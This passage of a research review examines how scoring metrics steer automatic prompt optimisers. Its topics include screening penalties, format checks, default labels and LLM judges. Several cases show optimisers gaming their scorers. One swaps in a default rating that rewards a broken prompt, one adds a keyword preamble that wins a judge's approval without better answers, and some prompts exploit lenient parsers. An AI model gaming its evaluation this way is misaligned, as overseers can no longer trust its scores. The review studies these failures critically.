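| Budget 12 | 0.905 ± 0.030 | 0.799 ± 0.043 | 0.706 ± 0.060 | 0.855 ± 0.007 |
| Budget 24 | 0.855 ± 0.050 | 0.811 ± 0.071 | 0.661 ± 0.091 | 0.832 ± 0.019 |

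With the smallest budget, the prompts changed as one would hope under a metric that penalises misses. The average prompt included about 69 more papers, of which about 28 were relevant and 41 were false alarms. Many reviewers would gladly accept that, but utility rose by only 0.003 because the share of extra papers that were relevant, about 41%, was barely above the 37.5% threshold.

A budget of 12 gave the best utility, with a gain of 0.008, or about nine more correct decisions in 1,076. The share of papers included hardly changed, so on average these prompts were slightly better at choosing which papers to include and no more lenient.

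With a budget of 24, the prompts became stricter. They included about 46 fewer papers than the baseline, and about 27 of those were relevant. This is a clear loss under the scoring, and utility fell below the baseline. The unequal penalties can't explain the stricter prompts, because they reward including more papers. Susnjak suspects that repeated revision fitted the prompts to peculiarities of the 59 validation papers.

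### How much the penalty explains

Susnjak calls the extra recall at budget 2 consistent with an effect of the partial credit for false alarms. However, no run used a symmetric metric (c = 0), so we can't tell whether GEPA would have raised recall anyway.

One of the optimised prompts has a rule to prefer "include" if it is unclear whether a paper went through peer review or duplicates another study. The reflection model could have written this rule because of the feedback text, whatever the value of c. After each miss, it received an instruction to prefer inclusion when uncertain, and after each false alarm, an instruction to include a paper only if the paper clearly met the criteria. Separating the effect of c from that of the feedback would require runs that vary c and keep the wording of the feedback neutral.

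Most of the differences are also small compared with the spread across seeds. A standard t-test on the paired differences that Susnjak reports gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the gain in utility at budget 12 and about 0.07 for the gain in recall at budget 2. These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because budget 12 is the best of four budgets and the five test sets overlap heavily, since they all come from the same 1,194 papers.

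The variation between seeds may be the most reliable finding. The share of papers included varied by 0.005 between seeds before optimisation and by 0.06 to 0.105 afterwards. The same metric, model and budget produced both lenient and strict prompts, so setting c did not determine the operating point. The choice of task model also mattered more than the budget. Optimised accuracy was 0.833 with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.776 to 0.797 with Qwen.

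Susnjak also gives utilities for other values of c, calculated by rescoring the same decisions. The last row below, for the degenerate policy, is an addition calculated from the prevalence.

| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.877 |
| Budget 2 | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.887 |
| Budget 6 | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.880 |
| Budget 12 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Budget 24 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
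| Include everything | 0.697 | 0.773 | 0.848 |

The lenient prompts from budget 2 rank highest at c = 0.6 but fall below the baseline at c = 0.2. This comparison can help a reviewer choose among existing prompts, but it doesn't show what GEPA would have written under a different penalty, because the score also guides the search. Susnjak makes the same point and recommends repeating the optimisation for each value of c.

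### Experiments that change the target

No published experiment seems to have done that with a prompt optimiser and a graded penalty like c. The closest experiments switch between whole metrics.

In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) used DSPy to improve a prompt that detects faulty code written by a language model. The optimiser chose worked examples to add to the prompt, once with recall as the metric and once with exact match, which here amounts to accuracy. They repeated the tests three times. With Llama 3.1 70B, optimising for recall raised recall from the starting prompt's 70.6% to 85.6%, while optimising for exact match raised it to only 76.0%. This is the best evidence that the choice of metric affects the balance between misses and false alarms.

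With GPT-4o mini, the same change of metric had a different effect.

| GPT-4o mini | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 64.0% | 58.4% | 100% |
| Optimised for recall | 70.0% | 63.7% | 96.0% |
| Optimised for exact match | 82.0% | 75.5% | 94.6% |

The starting prompt already found every faulty piece of code because it flagged far too much. Recall could not improve, so scoring on recall alone gave the optimiser little basis for choosing between prompts. The only improvement available was to remove false alarms, which recall does not reward. Exact match does, and optimising for it reduced recall hardly any more than optimising for recall alone.

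Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptFlow*, ran their own optimiser with GPT-4 on a Chinese news-classification dataset, targeting F1, precision and recall separately. Optimising for F1 raised recall and lowered precision. Optimising for recall raised it substantially with little loss of precision, so F1 rose too. Optimising for precision sharply lowered both recall and F1, which makes sense because a classifier can keep precision high by assigning a label only in the safest cases. But they report this comparison only in a chart, with no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to know how reliable it is.

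*CRS-Triage* (2026) makes the missing comparison for a trained classifier, which sorts emergency patients by urgency and can leave doubtful cases to staff. The researchers replaced a loss that penalises more harmful errors more heavily with an ordinary one and retrained the model. On the 80% of cases that the model decided itself, the penalty for triage errors rose from 0.208 to 0.258, while macro-F1, the average of F1 over the classes, changed relatively little. Training with unequal penalties can therefore change the kind of errors a system makes without much effect on a conventional score. A prompt optimiser, however, has to produce the same shift through wording rather than small adjustments to a model's weights.

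Whether such words exist depends on the model. The 2024 study of Cochrane reviews compared hand-written prompts with different degrees of bias towards inclusion. With a heavy bias, GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, missed no relevant paper in any review. Newer work has found weaker effects. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested a revised prompt and output format intended to raise recall on several models, but recall changed by between −0.06 and +0.01.

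Their results also suggest that F1 is a risky target for screening. They report an F1 of 0.47, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.38. They compare this with earlier work by Adam and colleagues, who tried 515 prompts and had an F1 of 0.276, with a precision of 0.185 and a recall of 0.836. The figures come from separate studies, so they don't show which prompts are better. But an optimiser that maximised F1 would select the first profile, which misses 62% of the relevant papers, over the second, which misses 16%.

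### More than two classes

With two classes, one number is enough to set the balance between misses and false alarms. With three or more, every error is a miss for the true class and a false alarm for the predicted one, as Susnjak notes. The metric therefore needs a cost matrix, which assigns a penalty to each pairing of true and predicted class. If correct answers get a penalty of 0 and one kind of error gets a penalty of 1, a designer still has to choose five numbers for three classes and 19 for five classes.

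The decision rule is still to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* explains that picking the most likely class is guaranteed to be optimal only if all errors carry the same penalty. The number of possible answers can also differ from the number of classes. For example, every paper is either relevant or not, but a screener might answer "include", "exclude" or "uncertain", with "uncertain" sending the paper to a person.

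Suppose that "uncertain" earns a fixed credit u and the other scores stay as they were, with c = 0.4. At the threshold probability of 0.375, including and excluding both earn 0.625 on average, and at any other probability the better of the two earns more. With a credit of 0.6, "uncertain" is therefore never the best answer. With a credit of 0.7, it is the best answer for papers with between a 30% and a 50% chance of being relevant. With a credit of 0.85, a prompt that answers "uncertain" to everything would beat Susnjak's baseline of 0.847. If c rises to 0.9, u has to exceed 0.909 before "uncertain" is ever the best answer, so u and c have to be set together.

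Elkan gives a quick check for unnecessary labels in a cost matrix: if one label costs at least as much as another whatever the truth is, the optimal policy never needs it. The check doesn't catch every unnecessary label. For example, a credit of 0.6 for "uncertain" passes because it is higher than the credit for a miss or a false alarm, but "uncertain" is still never the best choice.

Emergency triage is the area where researchers have taken these questions furthest with language models. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, used a language model to rewrite small programs, made up of prompts and the code around them, and kept the ones that scored well. One task was to sort 45 short case descriptions, 15 of each kind, into emergency, non-emergency and self-care. The score was

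0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × emergency recall

On these 45 cases, getting an emergency right is worth about 1.5 times as much as getting another case right, which is another mild preference, about as strong as Susnjak's. The best program raised emergency recall from 0.60 to 0.97 but did slightly worse on the other two classes. Accuracy also rose, from 77.3% to 87.1%, so plain accuracy would also have ranked this program above the starting one. Sviridov and colleagues did not vary the weights, so the contribution of the extra 0.15 is unknown. They also measured the result on the same 45 cases that guided the search. On 48 cases from another source, the program caught every emergency, but its accuracy was 75.1% because it treated too many ordinary cases as urgent.

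They guarded against the degenerate policy by rejecting any program with an accuracy below 50%. "Always emergency" would have scored 0.433, far below the starting program's 0.747, so it could not have won. But their search method keeps the best program for each of many profiles of behaviour, so it can keep a poor program if no better one has the same profile.

Their second task used hospital records and the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The score was

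0.65 × exact accuracy + 0.25 × range accuracy + 0.10 × recall for level 1

Range accuracy also accepts an answer that is one level too urgent. The search used batches with equal numbers of cases from levels 1 to 4, because the data had none at level 5. On such a batch, the formula is equivalent to scoring each case as follows (again calculated here from the published weights).

| True level | Exact answer | One level too urgent | Any other answer |
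|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | not possible | 0 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the formula, a model choosing between levels 2 and 3 should pick level 2 if that level's probability is at least 0.42. Between levels 1 and 2, it should pick level 1 if that level's probability is at least 0.33. These thresholds favour caution, but the formula gives zero whether a level 1 patient is placed at level 2 or level 5, although the second mistake is far more dangerous. Sviridov and colleagues measured severe under-triage after the search, which had no separate penalty for it.

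The ranking of the final programs depends heavily on the weights. On 2,000 held-out cases, the winner scored 0.648, with an exact accuracy of 62.0%, and recognised 52.9% of level 1 patients. A rival scored 0.624, with an exact accuracy of 53.5%, and recognised 79.8% of level 1 patients. Moving 0.08 of the weight from exact accuracy to level 1 recall would have reversed the order, and a hospital could reasonably prefer either program.

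However, when Sviridov and colleagues tried the rival on case descriptions from outside the hospital data, it classified every patient as an emergency. One of its rules treated a missing blood pressure reading as zero, which would be an emergency. The hospital records included initial vital signs, so the rule presumably did little harm to the rival's score during the search.

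## Format and validity checks as part of the objective

The penalties for misses and false alarms apply only if the scoring program can identify the model's answer. A person would read "I'd probably keep this one" as "include", but a program usually compares strings. The program in Susnjak's screening experiments trims spaces, ignores capitalisation and accepts "include", "included", "exclude" and "excluded". It rejects everything else, even "include" followed by a full stop.

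When an output fails a test like this, called a validity check, the metric still has to give it a score. Three common options are to score the output zero, deduct part of the score, or fill in a default and carry on. The choice affects which prompts the optimiser selects.

### Zero for an unreadable answer

Failures usually score zero. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, when a metric's code raises an error, GEPA records a failure score, which is 0.0 by default. However, DSPy does not pass format failures to the reflection model as feedback unless the user turns this on, so a prompt can lose points for a reason that is missing from the reflection model's feedback.

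A metric may give a right answer in the wrong format the same score as a wrong answer. If it does, and most outputs are unreadable at the start, fixing the format is the quickest way to raise the score.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, measured how much of such a gain comes from format. They gave four models the GSM8K mathematics problems and required a JSON object with the reasoning in one field and the answer in another. Their optimiser, AloLab, kept the prompt whose outputs were most often both correct and valid JSON. They also recovered the answers from invalid outputs so they could count correct answers in any format.

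With a short hand-written prompt, Google's Gemma 2 9B got 88.4% of the problems right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 95.7%. Both scored 0% on the combined measure because they wrapped every JSON object in a code fence (the backticks that mark a block of code), which the parser rejected. AloLab added a rule against code fences, and the combined scores rose to 87.4% and 95.2%, although the models got no better at mathematics. A parser that strips code fences would have raised the scores about as much without any optimisation.

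Format also affected which model scored highest. With the hand-written prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.3%, far ahead of the other three models, but after optimisation it came third. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on eight tasks and found that their rankings before and after optimisation agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.23 (1 means the same order). In one of its examples, a model returned empty values when extracting data from a delivery note, and the optimised prompt fixed this. The study ran each optimisation once, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

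Fixing the format can also change the content of the answer. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the hand-written prompt recommended LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. LaTeX uses backslashes, which often break JSON, and only 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were valid. AloLab replaced LaTeX with plain text such as "sqrt(5)". Valid outputs rose to 77.9%, and the combined score from 8.5% to 39.0%. Plain text suits a program that reads the answer but is worse for someone who wants to paste it into a paper.

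### A cap for a missing justification

Susnjak's metric gives an output with an invalid label a score of 0, but penalises a faulty justification less. Each output has a "checks" field, which should contain brief reasons for the label. If the reasons are missing or badly formatted, the metric caps the score at 0.6. A correct label then scores 0.6 instead of 1. A false alarm still scores 0.4 and a miss still scores 0, because both are already below the cap.

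A proper justification therefore affects the score only when the answer is correct. A wrong inclusion gets the same score with or without reasons, although those are the reasons a reviewer might most want to see.

The cap also changes the balance between misses and false alarms. The table compares it with some alternatives, but only the cap comes from Susnjak. The last column applies the earlier threshold calculation to a prompt whose justifications always fail the check.

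| Treatment of a bad justification | Correct label | False alarm | Miss | Include if the chance of relevance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Subtract 0.4, but never go below 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Multiply by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Score zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | No threshold |

Under the cap, a false alarm scores only 0.2 less than a correct exclusion, while a miss scores 0.6 less than a correct inclusion. This makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, up from 1.67 times, so a prompt that keeps breaking the format scores best by including more papers. Subtracting 0.4 instead would remove the preference for inclusion. Multiplying the score preserves the balance between the two errors, so it is safer if the designer has set that balance with care. The distortion disappears once the justifications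 are valid.

The reward for format is large compared with GEPA's gains on the labels. The unoptimised model's decisions score 0.847 if every justification is valid and 0.532 if none is. GEPA's best average gain in label utility at any budget was 0.008. Fixing the justifications on another 2.5% of the correct answers would have raised the score by the same amount.

The utility that Susnjak reports leaves out the format penalties, so it doesn't show how often the justifications were valid before or after optimisation. Some of the search may have gone into making them valid more often, an improvement that wouldn't appear in the published results.

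The check is easy to satisfy. Susnjak's tutorial version requires at least three words, so "yes yes yes" passes. The experiments used a stricter version, which requires two to five lines, with at most eight words per line and 30 in total. A good one-sentence explanation fails because it is on one line. But there is no minimum word count, so two lines containing only a hyphen each would pass.

Neither version tests whether the reasons are true. The reason "Reports an evaluation" gets full credit even if the paper doesn't report one. Susnjak added the cap so that the search would not drop the audit trail in pursuit of correct labels, and it does help prevent that. But a tidy list of criteria looks like evidence that the model checked them, and the score doesn't measure whether it did.

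The excerpt that Susnjak prints from the optimised prompt shows the effect of these checks. The starting prompt had two lines about the output, which asked for brief fragments and a one-word label. About half of the excerpt deals with format. It requires three blocks in a fixed order, with exact markers and no other text, and repeats the limits of two to five bullets and eight words per bullet.

The feedback text probably contributed as much as the cap. The metric attached the full output rules to its feedback on every case, including the correct ones. The starting prompt did not mention the word limits, so the task model could meet them only by luck until the reflection model copied them into the prompt. This is a sensible use of feedback, but Susnjak could have put the limits in the starting prompt and used the search to improve the screening.

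### A default for a missing score

Assigning a default label to unreadable outputs can reward a broken prompt. If a cautious reviewer counts every unreadable label as "include" so that no paper gets lost, a prompt that produces only gibberish will score the same as one that includes every paper. That score beats a working model's if the metric gives enough credit for false alarms.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a real case in which an optimiser tuned the prompt of an LLM judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. It started at 0.96, so the judge was off by about one point on average.

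In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a short placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained none of the expected rating fields. The parser caught the errors and, without reporting them, filled in a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings on average. The error against those ratings therefore fell to 0.92, and the system promoted the prompt that had lost its rubric. Wahi found the problem only through a human audit.

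No component malfunctioned. The constant that minimises mean absolute error is the median of the reference ratings, so a default near the middle of the scale can easily score better than a judge that consistently rates too high. Suppose the reference ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's mean absolute error is 1.25, while a constant rating of 3 has an error of 0.5. Always giving the default rating is another degenerate policy, and the parser carries it out by substituting the default for output it cannot parse.

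Wahi's report is useful because accounts of prompt optimisation in production are rare, but it has the weaknesses of a field report. It covers several months in 2026 and ten evaluation suites, nine on legal and commercial documents plus the code-quality suite of 54 repositories. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. All the models belong to one proprietary family, which Wahi does not name. The pass rates come from single runs. Repeating a run usually changed the result by one case at most, but in the smallest suite one case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points. The system is internal, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

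The reference labels vary in quality. Human contract reviewers labelled the compliance suites. In the code-quality suite, engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39.

Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure, noticed in the course of other work, and warns against inferring from the list how common each one is. The report is good evidence that such failures happen, but a poor guide to how often. It is also inconsistent about how the gutted rubric was caught. The main account credits the human audit, but a table of problems stopped by automatic checks counts the same incident. Neither problem casts much doubt on the mechanism, which anyone can verify with a few made-up ratings.

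### Good answers that the scorer rejects

Wahi also describes the reverse problem, in which a working prompt got no credit. An edit to the prompt changed the requested output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The task model returned a list in valid JSON with correct classifications, but the scoring script expected an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the prompt got a pass rate of 0% and the system undid the edit.

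By default, DSPy gives a score of zero when the metric raises an error. A bug in the scorer would then become part of the objective, and the search would avoid any prompt that triggers it, however good the answers are. Wahi's remedy was to accept an edit only after checking that it left the output format unchanged.

A third failure involved a threshold. In the compliance suites, the task model had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. The metric compared the words in its quotation, A, with the words that a human reviewer had marked, B, using the Jaccard overlap:

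J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of words the two have in common, divided by the number of words that appear in either. The quotation passed if J was at least 0.50.

Suppose the reviewer marked a clause of 40 different words and the model quotes only the 18 that matter. The overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and the answer fails. If the model quotes the whole clause along with 40 irrelevant words, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.50, and the answer passes. Wahi found that the metric failed answers for leaving out boilerplate or bridging a long passage with an ellipsis, as human reviewers often do, even though human readers judged those answers correct.

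A single evaluation with this metric would only understate the model's ability. But an optimiser can raise the score by adding an instruction to quote at length, which would give readers longer quotations they never asked for.

### Format compliance and task skill

Lenient scorers look for an answer anywhere in the output. This avoids rejecting good answers, but the score then doesn't show when a prompt breaks the format. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the effect of this on GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad (another optimiser that uses written criticism), with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

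The clearest results are from HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The starting prompt required the output to contain only a single JSON object. The metric, however, used the first JSON object in the output and checked only whether its answer exactly matched the reference. Optimisation raised the share of exact matches from 0.193 to between 0.406 and 0.536.

The optimised prompts led to far more recorded violations of the other requirements, such as citing only documents that were in the input. Han and Kim traced the increase to a single cause, which was that responses were cut off before they reached an answer. The new prompts made the model reason at length before the JSON object, and the experiment limited each response to 200 tokens (word fragments). Between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses, depending on the optimiser, were cut off in this way, and Han and Kim's rules counted each of them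 as a violation of every requirement about the content.

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every response contained a readable answer. Violations of the other requirements returned to about their original level, and exact matches rose further, to between 0.549 and 0.639. This analysis came after the main results, but the rerun tests the explanation directly.

The optimised prompts made the model more accurate but also made it write text that the prompt prohibited, even though the prohibition was usually still there. In 61 of 63 cases, the key phrase of a requirement remained after the rewriting. A lenient parser can handle the extra text, but a strict one would reject the whole response.

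Han and Kim also ran the optimisers with a stricter metric, which gave zero to any output that violated a requirement and reported the violation as feedback. These are the results on HotpotQA with the 200-token limit.

| | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, requirements not scored | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match, violations score zero | 0.474 | 0.186 | 0.377 |
| Nothing but valid JSON, requirements not scored | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
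| Nothing but valid JSON, violations score zero | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

With GEPA and TextGrad, the stricter metric improved formatting but lowered accuracy. The token limit did not cause the drop, because the accuracy gap remained at 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was probably lower because the stricter metric discouraged the model from reasoning before it answered. Such reasoning helps with questions like these, but Han and Kim did not test its effect separately.

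MIPROv2 kept the starting prompt in all six of its runs with the stricter metric on HotpotQA and a second question-answering task. That prompt scored close to zero because more than 90% of its outputs broke the format, mostly by including a code fence. Han and Kim did not find out why no rewrite beat such a low score.

Galeone and colleagues suggest that a strict format lowers accuracy somewhat in mathematics too. With the hand-written prompt, Qwen answered 47.5% of the MATH problems correctly, counting answers in any format. After optimisation, only 34.3% of its outputs were both correct and valid. This is weak evidence, because in two of the five runs the outputs had doubled backslashes that the parser could not interpret, which lowered the average. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by one percentage point or less for Gemma and GPT-4o. Their JSON had a field for reasoning, so the models could reason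 before answering without breaking the format. This may explain why their accuracy fell so little, and designers could easily copy it.

A combined score can also understate an improvement in skill. *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (2025) describes a system that writes prompts by choosing among known techniques, without a scored search. The paper reports that these prompts raised the score on a spatial reasoning task from 16.9 to 30.8, even though the share of answers in the wrong format rose from 0.7% to 13.3%. If the badly formatted answers all scored zero, accuracy on the rest rose from about 17% to about 36%.

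One alternative is to take format out of the search. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) adds a fixed block of text about the answer format after the part of the prompt that the optimiser can edit. This stops the optimiser from changing the format instructions, but the model may still not follow them. Han and Kim's results suggest this risk, since their models broke a format instruction that was still in the prompt.

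Constrained decoding is a more forceful method that blocks any token that would break the JSON. Galeone and colleagues tried it on GSM8K, where it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation. For all three models tested, the share of outputs that were both correct and valid was well below AloLab's. Gemma's share was only 15.3%, rising to 22.9% when a hand-written prompt was added. Galeone and colleagues did not combine constrained decoding with an optimised prompt, which would be the fairer test.

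### How the prompt lists the labels

Input formatting can matter too. Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Smart, Pay Less*, used prompt optimisers to sort products on the travel site Viator into categories such as "Canal Cruise" and "Food Tours". The starting prompt listed the possible labels, and they tried putting hyphens, numbers or letters in front of them. The labels stayed in the same order, and the prompt told the model to treat them all as equally likely.

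Choudhari and colleagues ran APE five times with each list style on products from Rome, Amsterdam and Lisbon, and its results changed noticeably when the list had numbers or letters. OPRO, ProTeGi and a hybrid of APE and OPRO were largely unaffected. They suggest that this is because the other methods added a definition of each label to the prompt, while APE's prompts contained only the names. Numbers and letters should affect a model's answers less when it also has definitions to use. They did not test this by adding definitions to APE's prompts. Another possibility is that a numbered list sometimes leads the model to answer with the number, which a scorer that accepts only the name would mark wrong.

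## When a language model does the scoring

Most of the metrics so far compare an output with a fixed answer, which doesn't work for essays. Two students can solve the same legal case correctly in different words, and a wrong answer can share most of its vocabulary with the right one. For this reason, *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 340 Swiss law exams, uses LLM judges instead of word-overlap measures. The judges score each answer against the professor's model answer, using a marking prompt that two legally trained members of the team refined by hand.

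Judges can also replace reference answers altogether. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, point out that companies often need a usable prompt before they have labelled data. Their optimiser, PDO, shows a judge the outputs of two prompts for the same input and asks which is better. It tracks which prompts win most often and writes variations on the current leader.

In both cases the judge's verdict is the metric, so the optimiser keeps whatever the judge scores highly, for good reasons or bad.

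### Random errors and steady preferences

A judge that makes mistakes at random is less of a problem than it sounds. Suppose that a share q of a prompt's answers are good, and that the judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong, whatever the answer is like. The average pass rate is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A prompt with 70% good answers scores 0.62 on average, and one with 60% scores 0.56. The gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06, but the better prompt still scores higher, and with enough examples the optimiser will pick it.

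Now suppose the judge accepts every good answer, but also accepts half of the bad ones that use the right technical terms. If the worse prompt tells the model to use those terms, its pass rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The better prompt, which lacks this instruction, gets 0.70. Adding more examples makes the optimiser more likely to choose the worse prompt.

Wahi gives examples of steady preferences from the judge that rated software repositories. One program kept allocating memory in a busy loop without releasing it, and would eventually have crashed. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, with praise for its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave this one 4 and described the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but treated a fault as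 a strength, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

Judges can also be consistently too harsh. One contract clause locked the customer in for 36 months, which broke the company's rules, and also contained a stray semicolon. The task model flagged the 36-month term, but the judge failed the answer for not flagging the semicolon.

Wu and colleagues measured how a weak judge affects a prompt search. For each of several reasoning tasks, they took 20 prompts of known accuracy and used PDO to search for the best one. With a perfect judge, PDO found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, it got close on two tasks, but on one about geometric shapes, the prompt it ranked first stayed between sixth and eighth place in true accuracy. On that task, when two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the right one only 59%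 of the time, where chance would give 50%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the right one 87% of the time. If Llama's mistakes had been random, PDO's top choice should have kept improving as the comparisons accumulated. It hardly did, which suggests that some of the mistakes consistently favoured the same prompts, though a longer run might have shown otherwise.

### Better vocabulary, same findings

The clearest case of an optimiser exploiting such a preference comes from Wahi's compliance suites, where the task model had to find faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong with each. A judge then decided whether each explanation meant the same as a human reviewer's.

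This judge relied heavily on particular words. In one case, the task model's output matched the reviewer's conclusion that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The output gave the reason that the contractor could not control revenue, and the reviewer had written that this was the wrong type of contract for such a clause. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

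The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of phrases that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change.

The problem showed up in a second measure that the preamble could not affect. Held-out examples would not have revealed it, as with the "No comment" answers that APE's prompts produced.

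The evidence is weaker than the jump suggests. Wahi does not give the precision figures or say how many explanations the judge scored. Each compliance suite has fewer than 20 cases. In a suite that small, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires a total of 5, 10 or 15. So either the number of explanations changed between the two measurements or Wahi pooled several suites.

Precision in finding defects also differs from the quality of an explanation. The judge had been failing some good explanations for using the wrong words, so the preamble may have helped answers that deserved to pass. But the judge also rewarded a preamble that was the same for every clause and so couldn't explain what was wrong with any of them.

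### A lenient and a strict judge of law exams

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt optimised to score well with one judge model also scores well with another. They used LEXam's open questions, which are in German and English and cover Swiss, European and international law.

Their optimiser was a version of ProTeGi, which criticises a prompt's failures and edits the prompt to address them. They ran it with four open task models: Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. Each task model also criticised and edited its own prompt. Two judges, Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3, took turns providing the scores and feedback, using the same marking instructions.

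Each run lasted six rounds. In each round, the optimiser took 60 questions, one from each course, and criticised the answers that scored lower than those given under LEXam's original prompt. It then chose between candidate prompts by their average score on another 240 questions, with four answers per question. The final test used 2,541 new questions.

The table shows how many points each tuned prompt gained over the original one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

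| Task model | Strict judge scores, prompt tuned on strict | Strict judge scores, prompt tuned on lenient | Lenient judge scores, prompt tuned on lenient | Lenient judge scores, prompt tuned on strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

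When the same judge did the tuning and the final scoring, scores rose by between 2.79 and 6.74 points. Each score had a standard error of about half a point, so these gains are too large to be explained by the chance selection of test questions. Every prompt also gained points with the judge it had not been tuned on.

Elganayni and colleagues emphasise that prompts transferred better from the lenient judge to the strict one than the other way round. For Qwen3-235B, the gains were 12.06 and 5.77 points respectively. But different judges scored these gains, and the strict judge's starting score was more than six points lower, which left more room to improve. It is fairer to compare both prompts under the same judge. The prompt tuned on the lenient judge won seven of the eight comparisons made this way, including three of the four scored by the strict judge.

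Elganayni and colleagues therefore advise people to optimise with permissive judges. That seems premature, because they compared only two judges, which differ in size and developer as well as in leniency. The gap in leniency was also modest, between 1 and 6 points on the original prompt, depending on the task model. They ran each combination of task model and judge once, with a fixed random seed, so the standard errors don't include variation between search runs, which was considerable in Susnjak's experiments with GEPA.

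### What the two judges' prompts contain

According to Elganayni and colleagues, the strict judge's feedback mostly penalised things that should not have been in an answer, while the lenient judge's mostly pointed out what was missing. The prompts reflect this. The prompt Qwen3-32B wrote under the strict judge tells the model to leave out facts and statutes that the question doesn't mention. It also contains narrow advice on taxing general partnerships, which presumably comes from one or two of the 60 questions.

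Under the same judge, Qwen3-235B wrote a prompt with a warning not to stray to other offences when a case concerns, for example, defamation. It cited Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code for defamation, which is oddly specific and wrong, since Article 303 covers false accusation and defamation comes under Articles 173 and 174. The prompt still gained about six points with either judge.

The lenient judge's prompts tend to offer a method. The one for gpt-oss-20b sorts questions into three types (Swiss law, comparisons between legal systems, and history or philosophy) and suggests a structure for each. The one for gpt-oss-120b, which the model wrote in German, lays out a six-part answer, asks for arguments on both sides and lets the model skip any part the question doesn't need.

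The contrast has exceptions. Under the strict judge, gpt-oss-120b wrote a prompt with a general four-step method, which also starts by identifying the type of question. It was the only prompt tuned on the strict judge that beat its lenient counterpart in any comparison. Under the lenient judge, Qwen3-32B's prompt also included narrow advice, such as an instruction about the duties of notaries. The general method itself may help a prompt transfer, and the lenient judge may only make such a method more likely.

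LEXam's original prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question, but the prompt that gpt-oss-20b wrote under the lenient judge includes the instruction "Write in German". A student who asks a question in English would presumably not want that. Yet this prompt gained 5.45 points with the lenient judge and 7.17 with the strict one, and Elganayni and colleagues report that scores improved for both languages. Either the model often ignored the instruction or the judges deducted little for an answer in the wrong language.

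### Whether the answers improved

Prompts optimised against one judge also gained points with the other in all eight transfers. If the prompts had worked by exploiting a quirk of one judge, such as giving higher scores for certain keywords, the other judge should not have scored them higher. Most of the improvement therefore probably did not come from exploiting quirks of a single judge.

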